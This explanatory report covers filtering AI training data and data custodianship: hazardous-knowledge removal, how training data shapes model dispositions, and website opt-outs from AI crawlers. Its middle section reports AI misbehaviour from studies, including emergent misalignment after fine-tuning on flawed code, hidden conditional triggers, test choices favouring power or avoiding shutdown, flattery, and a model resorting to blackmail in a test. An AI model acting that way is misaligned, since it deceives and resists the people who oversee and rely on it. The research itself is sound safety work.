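| Filter used throughout training | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

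The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options weren't shown side by side. They still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because comparing the options offers clues even without knowledge of the subject. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The higher general score in the last row comes mostly from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

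The filtered models also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison could withstand.

The results apply to factual recall in fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had scored above 50 percent on the original, easier test. They didn't measure whether anyone could use the models to do harm.

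### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In a similar experiment at Anthropic at about the same time, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each dataset.

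Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly, though the mathematics results were noisy.

Anthropic's drop of 2.9 points is closer to the *Deep Ignorance* results than its size suggests. On the original biology test, before the researchers excluded any questions, the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46 percent of the lead over guessing. Anthropic's unfiltered model had less hazardous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that left harmless abilities intact, and a stricter one might have removed more.

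The researchers compared six classification methods using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest at 0.96. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the two. More worryingly, the model trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

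Chen and colleagues suspect that their classifier test was unrealistic because language models had written the test documents. Real web pages are messier, so a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out what the filter did. That training is expensive for anyone outside a large company.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is hazardous, and it can also miss short hazardous passages in the documents that remain. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead.

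The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, those tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

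Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model with placeholders, it would need about one 7,000th of the computing power they had used. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to using about one 30th of the computing power.

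The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. In answers to patients' questions, one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria." After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model given the same training.

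The method is sensitive to mistakes. The best classifier disagreed with the researchers' own labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When they added random errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this makes the model worse at everything.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, as it did for viral proteins. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few it finds with a search tool.

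### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has tried removing data from the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of the earlier K3 with much more training after pretraining. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

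During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company attributed this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Moonshot removed both from the version it released and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

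The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

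The cuts had some effect, as the released model failed twice as often as the uncut version and scored below a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek, which solved 85.7 percent. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), of not releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

The released model is still much better at hacking than K3. The uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The loss is probably understated because the models had three attempts at each task. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 13 percent for K3, 54 percent for the uncut version and 43 percent for the released model. The cuts would then have removed a little over a quarter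 of the gain.

A likely explanation is that most of the ability to exploit flaws comes from general coding skill. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it can fail, write a program that triggers the failure and try again when that doesn't work. Debugging requires nearly all the same steps. Moonshot's test also supplied the code and a hint, so the model didn't need to remember much about the particular flaw.

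This is an inference, because Moonshot's comparison can't separate coding skill from other causes. The filter may have missed some security text. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it may have kept security knowledge from K3's pretraining. To rule that out, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without the security material, which would be enormously expensive at this size.

K3's results also suggest that coding skill alone isn't enough to make a model good at hacking. On Moonshot's test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent for K3.1 Pro, a modest gain compared with the jump in hacking. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 was well behind the leading models at writing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for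 the most capable US models. The extra training that produced K3.1 Pro covered hundreds of kinds of tasks and may have taught the model to persist through long problems and recover from mistakes, which would help with hacking even if none of the tasks involved security.

### Missing facts and search tools

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of the training data. A model that has never read about a particular mutation can't easily work out what it does. Hacking is different, because much of the skill can come from ordinary programming. A developer who wanted to remove it completely might have to remove so much code that few people would want the model. (Character traits raise a separate problem, since a model can pick up a tone or an attitude from almost any text.)

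Few dangerous tasks depend only on facts. Someone growing a virus in a laboratory would also have to work out why an experiment failed and decide what to change, so a model trained without hazardous text might do no better than guessing on a biology test and still be useful for troubleshooting.

A model that lacks only facts can also get them from its user. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

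A search tool can provide the same help even if the user doesn't know which paper to look for. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information doesn't gain much from the model. That is partly right, especially for a single fact on a public page. But a capable model can read hundreds of papers, pick out the ones that matter and explain them to a beginner, so it could help a good deal even if every paper is public. The reply was more convincing for the weak models in their experiment than it would be for an agent built on a model like K3.1 Pro.

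Developers can add other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. It stopped models from using the abstracts, but it failed against attackers who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without background knowledge would have to reason at length about what it found, which would give monitoring software more to examine. This helps only if the model writes out its reasoning and someone monitors it, and nobody can enforce either condition when a person runs downloaded weights at home.

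Dependence on outside text can be useful for a model that stays on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without hazardous material and connecting it to a restricted database only when a trusted user needs the material. A data custodian could run the database and decide each time who gets the information, instead of deciding once before training and losing control of whatever the model learned.

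### When one custodian holds a small part of the corpus

These experiments measure the effect of a developer removing a subject from the entire corpus, but a custodian can withhold only its own documents. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4 percent of the main corpus, or about 35 million documents. A publisher with 25,000 papers on hazardous biology would hold less than a thousandth as many, though many of the filtered documents were harmless. If other sites describe the same findings, withholding the papers would probably have little effect on what a model learns.

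Even a good filter can miss a fact that appears in many documents. Suppose 20 documents contain the same fact and the filter catches each one with a probability of 98 percent. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, though a model may need several copies to learn the fact reliably. If a custodian holds only one of the 20 documents, withholding it leaves the other 19 in place. In the earlier formula, D′ is then almost as good as D, and the gate has almost no effect.

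A custodian has much more influence over whether a model learns precise information that nobody else has published, such as unreleased measurements or detailed laboratory methods. The size of the collection hardly matters in that case, because a few hundred pages could be a model's only source for what they contain, even if they are a tiny share of its training data.

By restricting access to data, custodians may also make the effects of other people's filtering last longer, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue for viral data. In *Deep Ignorance*, each attempt to retrain a model took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford. Good training material is harder to get. The hazardous papers that O'Brien and colleagues used belong to a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and researchers must apply for access. O'Brien and colleagues also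 withheld their filtered pretraining data as a precaution.

A custodian has little hacking data to withhold. It could restrict a collection of working exploits, and Moonshot's result suggests this would make some difference if every developer lost access. But a model could still learn most of the skill of hacking from ordinary code and practice, which no custodian controls.

Custodians could also help by labeling what they hold. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned partly from papers that experts had sorted, and Anthropic's classifier tests were limited by a lack of real labeled documents. A journal or database that marked its hazardous material would give developers better examples for finding similar text elsewhere. The labels would also help attackers find the material, so a custodian would probably want to share them only with developers it had vetted.

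## Experiments on training data and model dispositions

A model that has never read about a particular virus may know nothing about it. Removing training data can't leave the same kind of gap in a model's dispositions, because a model always has some default behavior. If a developer removes every example of how to answer an angry user, the model will still answer angry users somehow, based on whatever else it has read.

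Since 2025, researchers have tested how far training data can shape what a model tends to do. Most of their experiments concern alignment, which here means that a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The web contains many stories in which AI systems turn on people, and a model acting as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, which made up about 9 percent of the data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves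 well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, and the bad one would help an AI that wanted power or wanted to avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held the rest back. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any later training.

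| Training data | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Adding bad examples had surprisingly little effect, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty. But even the held-out questions involved the same kind of choice as the documents, so a model could do well on them without behaving any better in a long, realistic task.

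All four models then went through the same later training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Timing made little difference. The final rate of bad actions was 15.2 percent when the good documents were added only in the last 1 percent of training, and 13.2 percent when they were added throughout. Adding the good documents also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

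OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then trained it to reason through math and coding problems. On the original questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, though the gaps were smaller. In most chat tests, the two sets of documents led to similar behavior. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems the model could pass only by cheating, neither set made a clear difference on average.

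Anthropic reports that training models on stories about admirable AIs, along with documents about the written principles for its Claude models, improved their behavior on tests quite unlike those texts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which principles were described in the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

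These results may conflict less than they seem to, because early documents matter most when later training leaves a choice open. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns ships to trade routes. A large model, GLM-4.5-Air, was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when doing so costs more. It was then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the ship chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

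The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones in which the dispatcher put profit before the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still recited and endorsed the charter when asked, so a developer who only asked the model about the charter would have missed the change.

Good examples could also weaken the effect of bad documents. When the early documents favored profit, 164 examples of following the charter cut profit-seeking from 92 to 46 percent. These examples had this effect because they came late and settled a question the other examples had left open.

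### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

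The original study also included a control in which users asked for the flawed code for a security course. Fine-tuning on that version mostly didn't cause the wider misconduct. This makes it harder for custodians to screen data by content, because training on two files with nearly the same code can produce very different behavior.

Bad advice can cause the same effect as code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it with bad advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. Good advice on the same questions didn't cause it. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, so someone skimming a dataset could miss the problem.

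Two studies measured how much bad training data it takes to make a model misbehave. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in a dataset of fixed size, misconduct appeared once about 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used only bad advice and reduced the amount. A model trained on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave misaligned answers around 45 percent of the time, and training on a random 5 percent of the examples, or about 295, produced roughly the same rate. One percent was too little in a single pass, but the most influential 1 percent, about 59 examples, produced most of the effect when the model trained on them repeatedly.

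The two experiments measure different things. About 300 bad examples can change a model that sees nothing else in fine-tuning, while the same 300 among thousands of good ones may appear to do nothing, though they may still have an effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent flawed code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model passed the standard test almost perfectly, but when the researchers told it to format its answers as code, 22.3 percent of them were misaligned. Some misalignment appeared this way even when only 5 percent of the data was flawed.

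Their result also complicates the most hopeful finding about emergent misalignment, that it seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues added up to 10,000 good conversations after the flawed code, their models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to reverse a model's misalignment with only 40 examples of safe financial advice, then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

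The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, or personas, in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen the persona that would give it, along with that persona's other habits. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Nadaf found a related pattern in a smaller model before any bad fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data.

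This is good evidence that personas contribute, but it doesn't settle why such narrow data has such broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. This fits the persona account but doesn't prove it. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, the model trained on "educational" code misbehaved at least as often as the one trained on plain insecure code, the opposite of the original result. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that each rival explanation rests on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet test them against one another. They also warn that reported misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cutoff for a bad score.

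Nearly all of these datasets are also artificial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, they saw broad misconduct only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Training on a hospital archive with a few careless messages in it probably wouldn't cause broad misconduct.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

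Removing bad examples from training data may keep a model from imitating them, but it may also leave the model poor at recognizing abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic: a plain instruction to be respectful, steering (shifting a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes), fine-tuning on good answers, and training on pairs of better and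 worse answers.

The table shows toxicity scores on one of their two tests, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic, although the difference was tiny for ordinary fine-tuning. Weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the clean one and did much less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. The benefit from steering peaked when 4chan made up around 10 percent of the training data and shrank above that.

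The likely reason is that toxicity can be suppressed without disrupting other concepts only if the model represents it distinctly. When a concept is rare in training, its internal representation largely overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing it also disturbs them. The researchers found some direct support for this explanation, since simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model whose training data included 4chan.

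These models were tiny by current standards, and rude language is a much simpler trait than deception. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because other experiments have found similar oddities. In the experiment with stories about AI, the model trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly ended up better behaved after later training than the one trained on ordinary text. OpenAI also found that documents about misbehaving AI sometimes led to better behavior than documents about well-behaved AI, and says it has no good explanation.

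### Removing bad examples and teaching good conduct

Filtering changes how often a model sees bad behavior but doesn't show it what to do instead. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations, so it had to rely on other text when a question described one. The documents showing good behavior often had an AI consider a harmful option and explain why it rejected that option. A model can learn from such documents how to recognize the temptation and respond to it. A filter that removes every mention of misbehaving AI would remove these documents too.

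Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared the two approaches more directly. They trained one model on text with the harmful documents removed. For other models, they kept those documents and inserted comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. They added the same kind of comment to an equal amount of harmless text. The models trained with comments were better than the filtered model at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers. Models trained with comments from the start also made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data.

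That last result conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late additions work nearly as well. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a third result: its models were safest in ordinary use when the intervention began partway through. The experiments used different models, documents and tests, so it's too early to say when good examples help most.

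Teaching can also go wrong. Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas that closely resemble a safety test improved its score on that test but not its behavior on other measures. Such training makes the test a less reliable measure of the model's behavior. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, which its author labels speculative, raises the possibility that a capable model could recognize the uplifting stories as propaganda and come to distrust the people who wrote them. None of the experiments described here has shown this, but none used a model for which it would be a serious risk.

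A data custodian who withholds data can achieve at most what filtering training data achieves. To teach a model good conduct, the custodian has to supply data, and a developer has to choose to use it.

### Who holds data about conduct

Hardly any of the data in these experiments has a gatekeeper. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because it was trained on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. No data access committee controls that text. A publisher could refuse to license a novel about a murderous computer, but a model would still learn the story from reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions. Developers write or generate most of the remaining material themselves, including principles, stories and sample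 conversations for fine-tuning.

Records of users' conversations are the biggest exception, and their custodian is usually the AI company itself. These records can affect dispositions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The records are also valuable for testing. OpenAI built one of its tests for deception from de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which an outside researcher couldn't have done without the company's help.

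Access decisions about these records have mostly concerned consent. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. The Allen Institute for AI comes closer to judging content with WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free use of a chatbot. It offers a version without toxic conversations to anyone but asks people to request access to the full one. Minder and colleagues took about 270,000 prompts from WildChat and had a model write new answers that expressed the values they wanted. The users' prompts made the data varied, but the disposition came from the answers, which the researchers could produce without asking a custodian for access.

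Crisis-line logs seem more distinctive, because they show trained counselors talking to people who may be about to hurt themselves. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers support by text message, shared anonymized conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer service software. Loris wanted to help service staff respond with more empathy, so the data was meant to shape manner as well as knowledge. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data. Critics objected to the commercial use and questioned whether people in crisis could really have consented. As with Foresight, the objections were about the purpose the data served and did not depend on a claim that the software would behave badly.

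Recordings of therapy and clinical interviews are usually harder to get. The University of Southern California shares DAIC-WOZ, a well-known set of interviews about psychological distress, with academic and nonprofit researchers who sign an agreement. This excludes most companies, whatever kind of chatbot they want to build. Once clinics' records come under the rules of the European Health Data Space, access could eventually depend on the chatbot's purpose. The rules ban developing products designed to be addictive, which might give an access body grounds to refuse therapy notes to a company building a companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking. The body could still approve an application for a chatbot that refers them to a doctor.

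None of the experiments described here used therapy or crisis records, so it's unclear how much difference such records would make. They would probably improve a model's skills, such as noticing that someone is in danger, more than its default manner, which a developer can also shape by hiring therapists to write sample conversations. If the records are withheld, chatbots will still get messages from suicidal people, and may rely more on forums and fiction as examples of how to respond.

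### What small amounts of data mean for a gate

Developers seem to need a good deal of data on a family of viruses to make a model skilled with it, and some of that data is slow and expensive to produce. But they may need only 164 examples to change what a model tends to do. Restricting access to such examples would achieve little, because a person could write substitutes in a few days or another model could generate them in minutes. Such generated text can even pass on traits that no reader would notice in it.

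Imperfect gatekeeping is also less effective when a small number of bad examples is enough to change a model's behavior. Suppose a custodian or a filter stops 99 percent of 30,000 bad examples. The 300 that get through are about as many as Paulo and colleagues needed. Whether they would matter in practice depends on the rest of the training data, since 300 would be a tiny share of the millions of examples a large developer may fine-tune on. Baines and colleagues' 164 examples made up 2 percent of a small dataset, and nobody knows whether the number or the percentage matters more in a very large dataset.

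Removing even the most harmful examples has a limited effect. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to the wider misconduct and removed the worst 20 percent. The misconduct rate fell only from about 45 to 40 percent, because the model could still learn much the same lesson from the rest. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had more success with a mostly harmless collection of conversations. Removing the examples that a forecasting system flagged often reduced misconduct. This filtering suits a developer cleaning its own dataset better than a custodian, who sees only part of a model's training data.

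The order of training also matters. A custodian might spend years controlling pretraining material, and a developer could then override that material's influence with a short round of fine-tuning. If the model is open-weight, any user can do the same.

A gate could be more useful for keeping bad examples out of a trusted collection than for keeping developers away from it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, notes that someone who alters public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. A custodian that records who contributed each item and checks later changes would make that harder. The custodian could also keep each item's context attached. If a hospital releases old messages that contain dangerous advice, marking them as mistakes might change what a model learns from them, as the security-course framing did for flawed code.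 The marking wouldn't be a complete safeguard. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on the course version could still misbehave when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

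## Websites that close their content to AI crawlers

Language models learn mostly from public web pages, which anyone can read without applying to a data access committee. In 2023 many website owners began trying to stop AI developers from collecting their pages. These owners are a kind of data custodian, but they had already published their data. Their experience therefore shows how much restricting access can achieve after data has been made public.

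### A request and three stronger controls

A crawler is a program that visits a web page, saves it, follows its links and repeats the process. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to collect training data. Many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has collected web pages since 2008.

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by adding a text file called robots.txt. The file names crawlers and lists the pages each should avoid. Two lines, one with the crawler's name and one that disallows every page, are enough to tell GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to avoid the whole site. A compliant crawler downloads this file first and skips the pages listed for it.

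A crawler can ignore robots.txt because the server doesn't normally check requests against the file and sends the page anyway. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a legal paper, adds that ignoring the file isn't clearly illegal, and that owners can't name a crawler they have never heard of. The file's rules also apply to crawlers rather than to uses, so an owner who blocks Common Crawl to avoid AI training also shuts out researchers who use its archive for other purposes.

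A login is a real barrier because the server withholds the page from anyone without an account. The owner can also require account holders to accept a contract. Network-level blocking refuses requests that appear to come from crawlers, based on their names, network addresses and behavior. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, which handles more than 16 percent of global internet traffic, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). A crawler can still get through by posing as an ordinary browser. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Cloudflare report that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers on sites that had disallowed its declared one.

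A licensing deal gives a developer permission, usually in exchange for money. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that several newspapers with such deals, including The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing others.

### How much of the web has opted out

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the first large audit of such restrictions, examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular training corpora. In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one major AI organization's crawler supplied about 1 percent of the text. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent overall and 20 to 33 percent among the largest sites.

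Those figures overstate what any one developer would lose by complying. Among the largest sites in C4, one of the three corpora, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9 percent of the text and blocks on Meta only 4.1 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, more than robots.txt did, but most crawlers can't interpret terms written for people.

Later studies counted websites instead of text, so their lower percentages don't mean that restrictions have eased.

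| Study | Date | What the researchers counted | Share with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text in three training corpora | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text from the largest sites in those corpora | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | The million most visited sites, blocks on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five EU countries, any AI training opt-out | 0.7–3.8% |

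The last row comes from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026). Lawenda also asked who had made the decision to opt out. The Czech Republic had the highest opt-out rate, at 3.82 percent, but 78 percent of its opt-outs came from a single e-commerce platform, Shoptet. In late summer 2026, Shoptet began adding an opt-out to its customers' sites unless the customers changed a setting. Without those sites, the Czech rate would be 0.84 percent. On platforms where site owners have to switch the opt-out on, at most 2.1 percent do.

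Lawenda's figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. A random sample of Slovak domains suggested that the Slovak list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Popular sites and news sites block AI crawlers much more often than other sites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2 percent of the thousand most visited sites blocked GPTBot, as did 34.2 percent of news outlets. The rate was 55.4 percent among outlets that a media-rating site scored high for factual reporting, and 3.7 percent among those it scored low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar divide between reputable news sites and misinformation sites that popularity alone didn't explain.

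### Whether AI crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy university website by changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. When the file disallowed the whole site, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied completely, but only 3 percent of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider and 20 percent of requests from PerplexityBot did. When the file left one section of the site open, only about 30 percent of GPTBot's requests complied.

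The researchers identified crawlers by their self-reported names, so an impostor could make an honest company look bad, and a crawler posing as a browser wouldn't be recorded under its owner's name. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited its test sites obeyed robots.txt. But in a separate test of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never downloaded the file.

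The best-known training crawlers therefore mostly comply. Chatbots that fetch pages to answer a user's question are less consistent. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues tested these fetchers between September and November 2026. Anthropic's almost always checked robots.txt first, but the researchers saw no requests for it from OpenAI's or xAI's. OpenAI argues that the rules may not apply when a person starts the request. xAI's fetcher also presented itself as an ordinary browser, which makes it hard to block. All three companies stored pages fetched for one user and reused them to answer others.

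In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. Once a site was in an index, blocking crawlers in robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers.

Blocking a company's training crawler can keep a page out of a model's weights, but a chatbot may still fetch the page to answer a question. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if the company trains on its users' conversations, the fetched text could then enter its training data.

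### Training models with and without the opted-out pages

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tests whether opt-outs change what models can do by comparing models trained on the same web text with and without the opted-out pages. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl. The filtered version excluded every page whose site disallowed at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025. This cut the text by 8 percent, with news, science and health sites losing the most.

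Researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 percent and the filtered model 42.8 percent. The filtered model's lead came from one test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other nine, the unfiltered model led by about 0.3 points on average, and both differences are too small to matter.

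The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, including those that still allowed crawling. This cut another 4 percent of the text, and the average score was 42.6. Scores didn't fall even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where news should help most.

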